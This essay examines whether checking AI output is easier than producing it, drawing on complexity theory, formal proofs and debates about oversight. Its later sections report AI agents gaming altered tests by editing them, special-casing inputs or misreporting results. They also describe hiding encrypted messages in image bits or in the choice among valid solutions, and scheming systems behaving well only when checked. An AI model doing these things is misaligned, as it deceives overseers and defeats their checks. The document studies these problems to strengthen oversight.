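For a given task, the overseer needs to know how many steps finding a solution takes compared with checking one, for inputs of that task's size. For example, the problem 3SUM asks whether a list of n whole numbers contains three that sum to 0. In the list −7, −2, 1, 3, 6, 9, the numbers −7, 1 and 6 do. The textbook method sorts the list, then takes each number in turn and looks for a pair that cancels it by moving inwards from the two ends of the list. Each pass takes at most about n steps, so the whole method takes about n² steps.

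To check three proposed numbers, one only has to find them in the list and add them up. If the answer is "no", there is nothing so simple to hand over, but longer proofs exist. Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026), in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, report that a verifier can check a suitable proof in roughly n^1.5 steps, or roughly n if she may make random choices and accept a small chance of error. For a list of a million numbers, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors, the costs are:

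| Job | Steps | Computer (a billion steps per second) | Person (one step per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find three numbers, or establish that there are none | 10¹² | 17 minutes | 32,000 years |
| Check three proposed numbers | About 5 | Under a microsecond | A few seconds |
| Check a proof that there are none | 10⁹ | 1 second | 32 years |
| Check such a proof using random choices | 10⁶ | A thousandth of a second | 12 days |

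Finding the answer takes about 200 billion times as much computation as checking it when the answer is "yes", but only a thousand or a million times as much when it is "no". These tasks all take polynomial time, so the gaps don't depend on whether P equals NP. An overseer can benefit from delegating even if the AI's task is in P.

The ratio isn't enough by itself, because the check also has to fit her budget. Suppose an AI claims that a formula with 100 variables has no solution. Trying every assignment takes about 10³⁰ steps. Alman and Vassilevska Williams mention a protocol in which a verifier who makes random choices can confirm the number of solutions in about 2^(n/2) steps, which is 10¹⁵ here. Checking is then a million billion times cheaper than exhaustive search, but at a billion steps per second it still takes about two weeks. (Doubly efficient protocols, which also keep the prover's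 work polynomial, exist for easier problems.)

For some problems, checking an answer is not known to be much easier than finding it unless the AI also supplies a proof. One example is all-pairs shortest paths (APSP), the problem of finding the shortest distance between every two points in a network of n points. A related operation, the (min, +)-product, combines two tables of distances. If either solving APSP or checking a proposed (min, +)-product can be done in n^(3−ε) steps for some fixed ε > 0, so can the other. But with a suitable proof and random choices, an overseer can check an APSP answer in roughly n² steps. Much of an AI's usefulness to an overseer could therefore lie in the extra material it provides along with its answer.

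### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

In October and November 2026, AI systems settled several old questions in computational complexity. The first concerned 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a formula with at most three variables in each clause can be satisfied. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi conjectured that, for some constant c > 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT takes at least 2^(cn) steps on formulas with n variables. This conjecture, the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), is stronger than P ≠ NP, which would allow running times such as 2^√n.

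The hypothesis is false. OpenAI announced a proof in late October, and Anthropic released its own shortly afterwards. As Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), OpenAI's algorithm decides whether a formula has a solution, and even counts the solutions, in a time of

(n + m)^O(1) · 2^O(n log log n / √log n)

where m is the number of clauses and O(·) hides constant factors. Because √log n grows faster than log log n, the exponent eventually falls below any fixed fraction of n.

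Dias and Lima (2026), in *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation*, illustrate one of OpenAI's methods with the formula (x1 or x2) and (x2 or x3), which has five solutions. If the two clauses had no variable in common, one could count the solutions of each separately and multiply. But they share x2. The method goes around this as follows:

1. Give each clause the value 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false. Multiply the two values and add up the products over all eight assignments. The total is the number of solutions.
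2. In the second clause, replace x2 with the mixture (1 − T)·x2 + T·x3, where T is an adjustable number. The total becomes 5 − 2T.
3. Set T = 1. The second clause now mentions only x3, so the formula splits into two parts, with 3 solutions and 1 solution. The total is 3 × 1 = 3.
4. Work out the slope of the line at this point, which is −2, and follow the line back to T = 0. The total there is 5, the number of solutions to the original formula.

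For a large formula, the line becomes a complicated curve, and it is hard to find enough values of T at which the formula nearly splits. The slopes also take a lot of computation.

Fortnow notes that the algorithm applies only to satisfiability with a fixed maximum clause length, not to NP problems in general. It doesn't speed up the travelling salesman problem, whose best algorithm still takes roughly 2ⁿ steps, or Subset Sum, the problem of picking numbers from a list that add up to a target, because translating either problem into 3-SAT adds too many variables. He gives the best running time for Subset Sum as roughly 2^(n/2), although the *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a list he compiled three weeks earlier, includes a slightly better algorithm that takes 2^(0.49n). He adds that subexponential algorithms for all of NP would require solving 3-SAT in 2^(n^o(1)) steps, and the new result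 isn't close to that.

According to *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026), some other problems do benefit, including Vertex Cover, the problem of finding a small set of points that touches every link in a network. The gain disappears if the chosen points must also form a connected network, because the natural translation into 3-SAT then needs around n log n variables.

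The algorithms also don't help with any formula small enough to write down. For formulas with a limited number of clauses per variable, Dias and Lima calculate that OpenAI's proof guarantees an improvement over trying every assignment only once the number of variables and clauses together has more than a billion binary digits. Anthropic's algorithm has a lower threshold. Majdoddin tightened its analysis for formulas with equal numbers of clauses and variables in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026). With that analysis, the algorithm is guaranteed to beat the best earlier ones from about 2⁴²⁰ clauses, or 10¹²⁶. The observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. Fortnow predicts in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that no version of the new algorithm will ever beat conflict-driven clause learning, a standard method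 in practical solvers.

Theorists had used ETH to argue that hundreds of other problems are hard. According to *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026), most of those arguments need only a small change. The paper proposes returning to a weaker assumption from 1990, the Satisfiability Hypothesis, whose 3-SAT form rules out algorithms that take 2^(n^(1−ε)) steps for any fixed ε > 0. The new algorithms don't violate it, because their exponent is smaller than n only by a factor that grows more slowly than any fixed positive power of n.

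### 3SUM and shortest paths

Theorists had also conjectured that 3SUM needs essentially n² steps and APSP essentially n³. Alman and Vassilevska Williams refuted both conjectures in October, with algorithms that take n^1.9992 and n^2.9995 steps. Anthropic's model Claude discovered the main algorithm, and the two researchers then simplified and strengthened it. Claude also verified the main results in the proof assistant Lean. *A simplified proof of polynomial improvements for 3SUM and APSP* (Karingula and Lovett, 2026) gives a shorter argument with weaker exponents. The idea is to compute only selected entries of a large matrix product. In this version, each entry is the sum of six products that many entries share, minus one product of its own.

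The effect on the ratio of running times is tiny. For a list of a million numbers, n^1.9992 is about 1.1% less than n². The running time would halve only for a list of about 10³⁷⁶ numbers. These figures leave out the constant factors, which Alman and Vassilevska Williams call "enormous", so the textbook method remains faster in practice.

The more important change is to the evidence for hardness. Theorists had shown that fast algorithms for many geometric problems would also give a fast algorithm for 3SUM, and took this as a reason to think no such algorithms exist. That reason no longer holds, so it is now an open question, for example, whether an algorithm can find three points on a common line, among n points in the plane, in n^(2−ε) steps. Decades of failed attempts had made these conjectures look safe. An overseer who assumes that an AI can't solve a problem because nobody has found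 a fast method is relying on similar evidence.

### VP ≠ VNP

On November 23, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. Unlike the October results, this one shows that a computation must take many steps. The table with rows (a, b) and (c, d) has the determinant ad − bc and the permanent ad + bc. For an n × n table, both are sums of the same n! products, except that the permanent has no minus signs. Yet a standard method finds the determinant in about n³ steps, while the best known method for the permanent takes about 2ⁿ.

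An algebraic circuit is a computation that starts from variables and constants, only adds and multiplies, and can reuse intermediate results. As Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), VP consists of families of moderate-degree polynomials that polynomial-size circuits can compute. VNP consists of sums of exponentially many values of such polynomials. The permanent is one of the hardest members of VNP, so the two classes are equal only if it is in VP. Anthropic proved that circuits for the permanent need size at least 2^Ω((log n)^(4/3)), where Ω hides a constant factor. According to Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), OpenAI's bound has 5/4 in place of 4/3. Both bounds eventually exceed every polynomial, so the permanent is not in VP and the two classes differ.

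Here too, we can infer little about a particular size from the growth rate. If the hidden constant were 1 and the logarithms were base 2, Anthropic's bound for a table with a million rows would be about n^2.7. That is less than the n³ steps the standard method takes to compute the determinant, which is supposed to be the easy case.

The result also doesn't establish a gap between finding and checking. Computing the permanent is at least as hard as counting the solutions of an NP problem, and a claimed count has no obvious short certificate. Algebraic circuits are more limited than ordinary programs, which can inspect the individual digits of a number, so P ≠ NP doesn't follow from the result either. The proofs themselves are a better example of easy checking. Both companies supplied versions that Lean can check, and Aaronson considers this a higher standard of certainty than mathematicians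 normally demand of a journal article.

### Is P versus NP still open?

P versus NP remained open on December 3, 2026, when Fortnow published the most recent of these posts. He is confident that P ≠ NP but doesn't expect a proof in his lifetime, from people or machines. He compares using language models on the problem to getting cavemen to work together to reach the moon.

Aaronson, also a complexity theorist, put his confidence in P ≠ NP at 97% before the refutation of ETH, 95% after it, and 96% after the proofs of VP ≠ VNP. A day later, in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026), he wrote that he felt for the first time that a proof of P ≠ NP "is not far". A further OpenAI result, a lower bound for matrix multiplication, had changed his mind. He had never expected such a bound to be much easier to prove than P ≠ NP.

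Fortnow's strongest argument is that nobody has a viable approach to the problem. His record on what AI can do is weaker. In June he complained that he couldn't get an AI to write a full Lean proof even of the trivial fact that swapping the "yes" and "no" answers doesn't change P. Less than six months later, two companies released Lean proofs of VP ≠ VNP on the same day.

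## Can work be easy to produce and hard to check?

P versus NP is about problems whose solutions are easy to check. Many tasks aren't like that, and some are easy to do even though no person or program can reliably check every result.

### Finding without checking

Goldreich's textbook chapter *The P versus NP Question* defines two classes of search problems with short solutions. PF ("Polynomial-time Find") contains the problems that a polynomial-time algorithm can solve, and PC ("Polynomial-time Check") contains those whose solutions a polynomial-time algorithm can check. PC is another name for FNP, and PF is the broad version of FP, the version that doesn't require solutions to be checkable in polynomial time.

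Whether PC is part of PF is an open question, since this is true exactly when P = NP. One might expect the reverse to be obvious, because anyone who can solve a problem should be able to recognise a solution. But PF is not part of PC. The earlier problem about computer programs, for which 0 is always a right answer and 1 is right only if the program eventually stops, is in PF but not in PC. Goldreich defines such a relation for any set S whose membership no algorithm can decide. The answer 0 is right for every input x, and 1 is right only when x is in S, so a method for checking the answer 1 would also decide which inputs are in S. (He swaps the two labels.)

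A milder version of the example avoids undecidable sets. Let x be a logical formula, and let the answer 1 be right only when x has no solution. Answering 0 is still trivial. For the three-clause formula used earlier, the answer 1 is wrong because (true, false, true) is a solution. But a fast checker that worked for every formula would decide which formulas have no solution, so P would equal NP. If NP and coNP differ, the answer 1 can't always come with a short certificate either.

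Checking is harder than finding, as in these examples, only when an input has more than one right answer and the producer can give one that the checker would not have given. If every input had at most one right answer, a checker could run the solving algorithm and compare the results. Yes/no questions are similar, because a checker can ignore the evidence and work out the answer. Goldreich calls such a checker "quite an abuse of the term" but accepts it as legitimate.

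Goldreich sees something "feigned" in problems whose solutions nobody can efficiently recognise, and writes that it isn't clear why anyone should care about such solutions. That is a sensible way for a theorist to choose problems. An overseer has less choice, because she may badly want a program without security holes even if she couldn't recognise one.

### Wentworth's halting programs

John Wentworth gives a similar example in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*. Any beginner can write a program that halts, but no algorithm can determine for every program whether it halts.

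Wentworth thinks that people who have studied P and NP get their intuition from a biased sample. NP contains only problems whose solutions are easy to verify, so P ≠ NP could show at most that verification is easier than generation for some of those problems, which he calls "rather a less impressive claim".

A commenter objected that this argument uses "generate" in two senses. Someone factoring 8051 is given the problem, whereas someone writing a halting program can pick any program. But the example still fits the definition of a search problem. Let the input be a length limit n, and let a solution be any program of at most n symbols that halts. Finding a solution is easy once n is large enough to fit a trivial program, but no algorithm can check every candidate. The objection doesn't apply to Goldreich's relation, because its input is fixed in advance.

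Another commenter suggested the more ordinary example of producing a semiprime, which is a product of two primes. Multiplying 83 by 97 immediately gives 8051. A checker who receives only 8051 has to factor it, and nobody knows a fast way to do this for a number with hundreds of digits.

### Rejecting unclear work

Paul Christiano accepted the mathematics but doubted that it matters for delegation. He thought most people's intuitions come from everyday experience, where reviewing papers is easier than writing them, investigators often catch fraud with a tiny fraction of the effort that went into it, and people can tell software is useful to them more easily than they could write it.

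He compared Wentworth's task to making a pile of sand more than 6 inches tall. Anyone can make a 12-inch pile. If someone delivers a pile of 6.0000001 inches, checking it would take very precise instruments and a philosophical discussion of what "tall" means, but the customer can avoid this by asking for a taller pile. Similarly, someone might submit a program that searches for a contradiction in the standard axioms of arithmetic and halts only if it finds one. An overseer who wanted a program that halts doesn't have to determine whether the axioms are consistent, because she can reject the program and ask for another.

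In terms of search problems, the overseer replaces R with a smaller relation R′ that she can check. For halting programs, R′ could consist of programs with no loops or recursive calls, as another commenter suggested. For Goldreich's relation, R′ could include only the answer 0. Her check is still sound, because everything in R′ is also in R, but it rejects some good work. Similarly, many websites accept only a simpler format such as Markdown because it is hard to verify that HTML is harmless.

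This works well if every task has a solution in R′ and the overseer doesn't mind which solution she gets. She can lose a lot if the best solutions are outside R′. Christiano acknowledged this in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation. If an AI supports its design for a particle accelerator with an argument about physics that people can't understand, they can approve the design and see what happens, or they can refuse. Always refusing in such cases would permanently rule out a large range of things the AI could do for them.

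### Flaws that nobody notices

Wentworth replied that borderline cases are only part of the problem. A verifier has to handle any input, and an adversary can search for one that fools both the verification procedure and the person relying on it. Asking again doesn't help when flawed work looks fine.

A comment on a later post by Wentworth, *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), explains the difference using code review. If a reviewer can't tell whether some code is correct, she can reject it or ask for an explanation. The danger comes from code she feels sure about but has misjudged. Rejecting unclear work is therefore safe only if the work that seems clearly good is good. A reviewer's impression that code looks fine doesn't guarantee that it is, unlike a test such as "contains no loops", which guarantees that a program halts.

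Wentworth argued that reviewing papers seems easier than writing them only because reviewers don't have to catch every problem. He thought almost nobody would feel competent to review if missing a problem carried a death sentence. Christiano answered that nobody would be competent to write papers either if including an error carried the same penalty. He thought a meaningful probability of catching fraud is enough for delegation.

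How high the chance of detection must be depends on how much harm one undetected failure can do. A company that catches a third of false expense claims can make cheating unprofitable, because employees submit many small claims and stand to lose their jobs. If an AI could cause irreversible harm with one piece of hidden code, a one-third chance of catching it would be far too low.

Christiano also suggested, as Leike did, having AI systems point out flaws. An attacker can concentrate on one weak point, while a reviewer without such help has to examine the whole program. Christiano challenged Wentworth to produce software with a vulnerability that people would struggle to confirm even after someone had pointed it out.

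Wentworth replied that people would mostly fail to notice such examples even if they were common, so not having seen any is weak evidence. He also mentioned juries, whose unreliability suggests to him that ordinary people often can't tell when one lawyer has correctly identified a flaw in another's case. (A commenter offered other explanations, such as courts failing to explain the criteria or jurors ignoring them.)

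Christiano gave a better answer. He pointed out that difficulty comes in degrees, so researchers can look for flaws that take one hour to confirm, then ten, then a hundred. In software they can also settle disputes by experiment, because someone who claims to have found a vulnerability can prove it by exploiting it. He had looked at results from the Underhanded C Contest, whose entrants write innocent-looking code that secretly misbehaves. Laypeople could recognise the tricks fairly quickly once someone showed them where to look.

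This is evidence that people can confirm flaws in short programs written by other people. It doesn't show that people can tell whether a critic is right when it reports no flaw. A commenter pointed out that after fixing one reported problem after another, people still have to decide whether to believe the AI when it says everything is fine.

### Asking for a proof

Another commenter thought the halting example left out an essential part of verification, because the program's author gives no reason to believe that it halts. If the overseer demands a proof along with the program, she only has to check the proof, and she can reject any that is too hard to follow.

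This reply answers many of the examples. Someone who produced 8051 by multiplying 83 by 97 can hand over the two factors, and a computer can quickly test whether they are prime. The same method works whenever the producer uses an efficient procedure that the overseer knows always gives good results. The record of how the producer made the output then serves as a certificate, even if the output alone is hard to check. If the procedure makes random choices, the producer can list them, and the overseer can repeat the procedure with the same choices and compare the results.

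But the method requires a procedure that the overseer already trusts. A neural network's calculations are also a record of how it produced an answer, but repeating them would show only that the network gave that answer. A proof also has to establish the claim the overseer cares about. In a later post, Wentworth imagines an AI handing him a mathematical proof that a particular fridge is the best one for him. He couldn't verify it, because he doesn't understand his own values well enough to tell whether the proof's assumptions about them are correct.

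In that post, Wentworth traces most of his differences with Christiano to this dispute. He expects that if he thoroughly researched a random object in his house, he would usually find a fault he hadn't noticed but would have paid to fix. Manufacturers have little reason to fix faults that buyers can't see. He therefore expects AI-produced alignment research to have hidden faults too, though he still thinks there is a significant chance that people will successfully delegate most of it.

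Even if he is right about household goods, this doesn't show that checking is harder than making. A buyer who can't find the faults in a fridge is unlikely to build a better one. So Christiano's comparison between checking and producing still holds for much ordinary work. But it isn't enough for oversight, because an overseer can be much better at judging a piece of work than at producing it and still miss a fault that matters.

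### Informed oversight

In these arguments the overseer usually knows less than the AI. Christiano described a problem, called informed oversight, that can arise even when she is more intelligent than the system she supervises. Taylor et al. (2016) explain it using a system that writes novels. The system could copy an existing novel and apply a simple rewriting scheme so that a text search wouldn't find the original. A person comparing the two books would see the plagiarism immediately, but the overseer has only the new book and doesn't know which old one to compare it with.

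The original novel would be a short, convincing certificate of plagiarism. The system could identify the book it copied, but it has no incentive to do so for the evaluator. Taylor et al. distinguish this problem from the scalable oversight problem in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, where the main difficulty is that human feedback is expensive. Here the difficulty is that the system is complex and possibly deceptive, and feedback could be cheap.

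Arbital's *Informed oversight* states the problem more formally. An overseer B judges an action y taken by an agent A and gives it the reward B(y), while the action's real value to her is U(y). She wants B(y) to estimate U(y) well enough, given what A knows, that A maximises U(y) by maximising its reward.

Suppose that the system's best original novel would earn a reward of 6 and a copied classic would earn 9. If the overseer detects copying with probability p and then gives 0, copying earns 9(1 − p) on average, which is less than the original novel earns if p is more than 1/3. This is the kind of case Christiano had in mind when he said that a meaningful chance of catching fraud is enough. But the probability has to be high given what the system knows. If the overseer catches half of all plagiarism but never recognises books from one obscure publisher, a system that knows this can copy only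 those books.

Taylor et al. give a second example in which more intelligence wouldn't help at all. System A generates pictures of cats, and system B has to make sure that A isn't sending messages to system C. A encrypts a message with C's public key and hides it in the lowest-order bits of a picture. Those bits are random in an ordinary picture, and the encrypted message also looks random to anyone without C's private key, so B can inspect every bit and still have no effective way to detect the message. The best defence may be to change the picture instead of judging it. B can replace the lowest-order bits with random ones, which destroys any message they contained.

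*Informed oversight* also discusses letting the overseer see the agent's thought processes, so that she can use everything the agent knows. In the case of the plagiarised novel, she might find the title of the original there. But the thought processes would be of little use to her unless she understood how the agent thinks.

### Work that has to be right the first time

Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, goes further in *AGI Ruin* (2022), arguing that no AI output that people could check would be powerful enough to save the world from dangerous AI. In his view, a plan that powerful would work through parts of the world that people don't understand well, so they couldn't tell what it would do by reading it. He writes that people might solve alignment with a hundred years of ordinary science and unlimited retries, but he expects that they will have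 to get it right on the first critical try.

Christiano published his disagreement the same month, in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. He agrees that powerful AI has a good chance of deliberately and irreversibly disempowering humanity. But he thinks Yudkowsky is probably wrong about checking, and certainly overconfident, because verifying work is much easier than producing it in almost every field of research and development.

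That record is good evidence that AI could contribute a lot of checkable research. It is weaker evidence about a plan that people must approve before anyone can test it, since engineers usually verify designs partly by building them and seeing what fails. Yudkowsky's claim covers every possible output, so examples of uncheckable plans are not enough to establish it. Even if he is right about any single decisive output, a long series of modest, checkable results might achieve the same thing.

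### Which alignment research can people check?

Joe Carlsmith distinguishes experimental from conceptual alignment research, which makes this disagreement easier to assess. He adds a third category, "number go up" work, where a measurement shows whether the work succeeded.

| Kind of work | How people judge it | Example in alignment research |
|---|---|---|
| "Number go up" | A quantitative measure | Reducing how often a model cheats on its tasks |
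| Normal science | Experiments, predictions and sometimes mathematics | Working out how a model's internal circuits function |
| Conceptual research | Thinking and arguing | Describing threats that nobody can yet test for |

Carlsmith attributes the success of normal science to feedback from experiments and to formal methods, and observes that fields tend to struggle where these are missing. Economists often can't run controlled experiments, for example, and theoretical physicists find it hard to settle debates that yield no testable predictions. Work can involve deep new concepts and still be easy to test. Einstein's theory of relativity doesn't count as conceptual research in his sense, because it made predictions people could check.

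Experiments help only if the results can show what went wrong. Wentworth describes a product that needs all 100 workers to do their jobs correctly. If it fails, a worker who made one connector may never find out whether that part was to blame. Carlsmith also considers normal science harder to evaluate than work with a single clear measure. He would add help from AI, such as splitting an evaluation into smaller tasks, but he doubts that this always works. A large team of typical crowdworkers would probably struggle to judge new research in string theory, even with the work divided up and AI systems debating the main points.

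But Carlsmith's goal is AI that can do alignment research as well as the best human experts, and that work is much easier to evaluate than a superintelligence's. If people could never recognise good alignment research at that level, they couldn't solve the problem without AI either. However, they usually have good evidence that a human colleague is trying to do good work, and they may lack it for an AI. Carlsmith calls using this kind of evidence process-focused evaluation, and examining the work itself output-focused evaluation. For AI, evidence about the process might come from studying how a model behaves in cases where people can check its answers, or from examining its internal workings.

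He therefore suggests automating experimental alignment research first and using it to improve methods for evaluating conceptual work. AI systems could run many experiments on oversight techniques, including ones that people hadn't thought of. The plan depends on whether techniques that work on testable questions also work on questions where nobody can look up the answer.

A scheming AI, meaning one that deliberately deceives people to gain power, could behave well whenever it expected people to check its answers. Its past behaviour would then no longer be good evidence about the rest of its work, and the overseer would have to rely on checking each output. For this reason, Carlsmith is more optimistic about getting safe experimental research from such an AI than safe conceptual research, though he would prefer not to use one at all.

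## What does a passed check leave unchecked?

In the best case, the AI's output comes with a certificate that passes the check, and the overseer then knows that R(x, y) holds for this task and this output. She still doesn't know whether R is the relation she wanted, or why the AI returned this y when others would also have passed. If the AI returns no y, she has nothing to check.

### Testing the wrong relation

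The specification gap is the difference between the condition an overseer checks and the condition she wants. For example, a software test runs a program on one input and compares the result with an expected value. A set of tests covers a limited number of inputs, but the programmer wants the program to work on every input. A program that looked up the expected values in a stored list would pass every test and be useless on other inputs.

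*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measured how often AI agents exploit this gap. The researchers altered the tests in two programming benchmarks to contradict the written instructions. For example, the task might be to write a function that recognises primes, while a test accepts only the answer "not prime" for 7. The researchers told the agents to follow the instructions, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was wrong, so an agent could pass only by cheating.

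GPT-5 cheated on 76% of tasks from SWE-bench, which involve fixing problems in real software projects, when the tests were altered to expect one wrong value. When the tests demanded two different results for the same input, it cheated on 54%. On short algorithm problems from LiveCodeBench with one wrong value, the rate was 2.9%. Some agents edited the tests, and others added a special case for the tested input, such as "if x is 7, return False". To pass two contradictory tests, an agent could write a function that counted its own calls and changed its answer, or return an object programmed to count as equal to anything.

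Cheating rates depend heavily on the setup. On LiveCodeBench tasks with contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated up to 92% of the time under looser instructions and 1% under the strictest. On SWE-bench, stricter instructions reduced its rate only from 66% to 54%. Hiding the tests nearly eliminated successful cheating, but the agents then solved fewer of the original tasks. Language models that monitored the agents' transcripts caught 86–89% of the cheating on LiveCodeBench but only 42–65% on SWE-bench. All these figures come from agents that had no honest way to pass, so they don't measure how often agents cheat on tasks they can solve.

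Newer models seem to cheat less. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) describes a report that found this for the latest OpenAI and Anthropic models. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) gives tentative results from November on an unfinished benchmark of tasks with tempting shortcuts. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time on average, and the next-best model, Opus 5.5, cheated about 30% of the time. But Fable's rate on one task depended on whether the prompt mentioned a benchmark, and on a separate task with a flawed grader, it still did an unusual amount of work outside the part of the program that the grader measured. Its cheating was also easy to miss. The researcher first thought the automatic graders had flagged honest solutions by mistake, because the numbers in Fable's descriptions differed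 slightly from those in its code.

### Code that passes and code that people want

Code can legitimately pass its tests and still not be good enough to use. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, had Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt 18 real tasks from two open-source projects. The agent couldn't see the tests, which made cheating much harder. According to METR's *Algorithmic vs. Holistic Evaluation* (2025), its code passed them 38% of the time. METR's researchers then reviewed 15 submissions by hand, including four that had passed, and judged that the projects could not use any of them as they stood. All four passing submissions lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had inadequate documentation. The researchers estimated that repairing the passing submissions would take 26 minutes each, compared with an average of 1.3 hours for the original human work.

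That sample was tiny, and the reviewers didn't maintain the projects. In a larger study, METR (2026) asked four maintainers to review 296 AI-written changes to three projects. Most of the changes had passed SWE-bench's tests. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each change. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, and approved only 68% of them. To allow for this strictness, METR divided the AI systems' approval rates by 68%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests. Their reasons included poor style, damage to other parts of the software and failure to fix the original problem.

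METR doesn't treat the result as a limit on what AI can do, because the newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the agents had no chance to respond to feedback, as a human developer would. The maintainers' approval isn't a precise relation either, since they approved only 68% of the work that their own projects had once accepted.

Human approval doesn't catch everything. Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, followed 6,774 AI-written changes that projects had accepted, along with 5,044 human-written ones from the same projects and period. The odds of needing a later fix were 1.62 times as high for the AI changes. (Agents and people may have worked on different kinds of task, which could explain part of the difference.)

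A check can also be too strict. OpenAI points out that programmers often write tests to confirm one particular change, so the tests may reject other valid solutions. This seems to be rarer in SWE-bench Verified, the version METR used, because people had screened its tests. When METR's maintainers looked at changes that had failed the tests for 27 problems, they found only one problem where the tests had rejected good work.

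### Proving the wrong statement

Proof assistants such as Lean have a much better check. The input is a formal statement, the solution is a proof, and a small program called the kernel checks every step. In practice, the only ways to get a false result past it are to exploit a bug or to prove something other than the intended theorem.

Bugs do occur, and Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), writes in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that AI agents are very effective at finding them. After two reports on kernel bugs in August, the October release of Lean added four more kernels, so that users can check the same proof with several kernels. One of the new kernels, con-leche, comes with a formal proof that it can't accept a proof of a contradiction, assuming that set theory is consistent. Breitner (2026), who created con-leche with the help of AI, reports in *Riemann con leche* that people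 used it in November to check the AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis. He has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being asked to.

A better kernel doesn't help if the formal statement is wrong. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives the example of stating Fermat's Last Theorem as "aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3". Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false.

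This mistake is harmless because no proof of a false statement will pass. Mistakes that make a statement easier to prove are dangerous. If the statement had required n to be both at least 3 and at most 2, no number would meet the condition, so the statement would be trivially true and Lean would accept a one-line proof.

In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an internal model, covering 372 problems. *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (Retraction Watch, 2026) reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that two others depended on. About 45% of the manuscripts came with some Lean code, but none of the three withdrawn ones did. This is consistent with Lean catching such errors, but the withdrawals had a single cause, so they count as only one piece of evidence.

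Lean code that accompanies a paper does not always prove the paper's main result. Xena counts 290 theorems with code, and for about 38 of them (13%) the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only Corollary 5.4 of the paper. OpenAI never claimed that the code proved more than this. The difference can also be smaller. Computational Complexity notes that the Lean proof that refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis gives a slightly weaker bound than the paper.

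An expert can usually check quickly whether a formal statement matches the intended one, but not if the statement relies on definitions missing from Lean's human-checked library. A formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, needs more than 10,000 lines of extra code. An AI system from the company Axiom proved the classification of finite simple groups, which lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The relevant definitions take up about 5,600 lines in an AI-written library, and Xena's author hadn't met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important ones.

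The author considers the proof's existence by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right. The proof does rule out some errors. If a faulty definition had left one of the groups off the list, the theorem would be false and no proof would exist. But a definition that let too much onto the list would make the theorem weaker and possibly easier to prove.

The person who needs the answer should therefore read the formal statement, especially if the AI wrote it. According to Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026), researchers give Axiom's system a problem in ordinary language, and the system translates it into Lean before proving it. In that case the AI chooses both the statement x and the proof y, and the kernel only checks that y proves x.

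### Choosing among valid solutions

Suppose the overseer has closed the specification gap, so R is exactly what she asked for. The formula used earlier has two solutions, (true, false, true) and (false, true, false). Both pass the check, so the AI can choose between them for reasons of its own. For example, it could use the first to mean "yes" and the second to mean "no" in a message to another AI system.

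This choice can carry one bit of information. Ten copies of the formula, each with its own variables, have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combined solutions, so a choice among them can carry ten bits. In general, a choice among N solutions can carry log₂ N bits. A long computer program can carry far more, because its author can vary the names, the layout and the method.

*Unexploitable search* (Pfau and Irving, 2025) calls this the exploitable search problem. Besides sending hidden messages, an AI could use its freedom to pursue a secret goal, for example by writing working code that leaves an opening for a later attack. The paper focuses on tasks where no single bad output would be catastrophic, but where an AI could do harm by making many slightly bad choices that serve the same goal.

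The overseer could try to remove the choice by asking for the first solution in alphabetical order, with "false" before "true". For the small formula, this is (false, true, false). But she then has to confirm that no earlier solution exists, and such a claim may have no short certificate.

Another approach, which theorists use when they need randomness, is to apply a random function that turns each solution into k bits and accept only solutions whose bits are all 0. Each extra bit roughly halves the number of acceptable solutions, so an AI with no better method than trial and error would need about 2ᵏ attempts to find one. Pfau and Irving think k might have to be in the thousands.

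Rewarding the AI for varied outputs also has a problem, because it could vary the names in its code and keep the same security hole. They suggest training two AI systems, Alice and Bob, on a game instead:

1. Bob sees the task and secretly chooses a rule that labels some outputs "evil".
2. Alice, who doesn't know the rule, produces an output.
3. If the rule doesn't label her output evil, Alice wins.
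4. If it does, Bob wins only if he can produce a different output that scores about as well and isn't labelled evil.

If Alice always answers the formula with two solutions by giving (true, false, true), Bob can label that solution evil, present the other one and win every time. If she chooses between the two by tossing a fair coin, he can't win more than half the time. Tossing the coin is her best strategy, and it leaves her no way to send a message through her choice.

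With unlimited computing power, the same reasoning leads Alice to choose each high-scoring output with equal probability. Pfau and Irving then assume that every bad output has a good one nearby that scores about as well, such as the same program without its subtle flaw. They conclude that at least half of Alice's outputs would be good. But this follows only if different bad outputs have different good neighbours. If one correct program had a thousand flawed versions that scored equally well, Alice would nearly always choose a flawed one.

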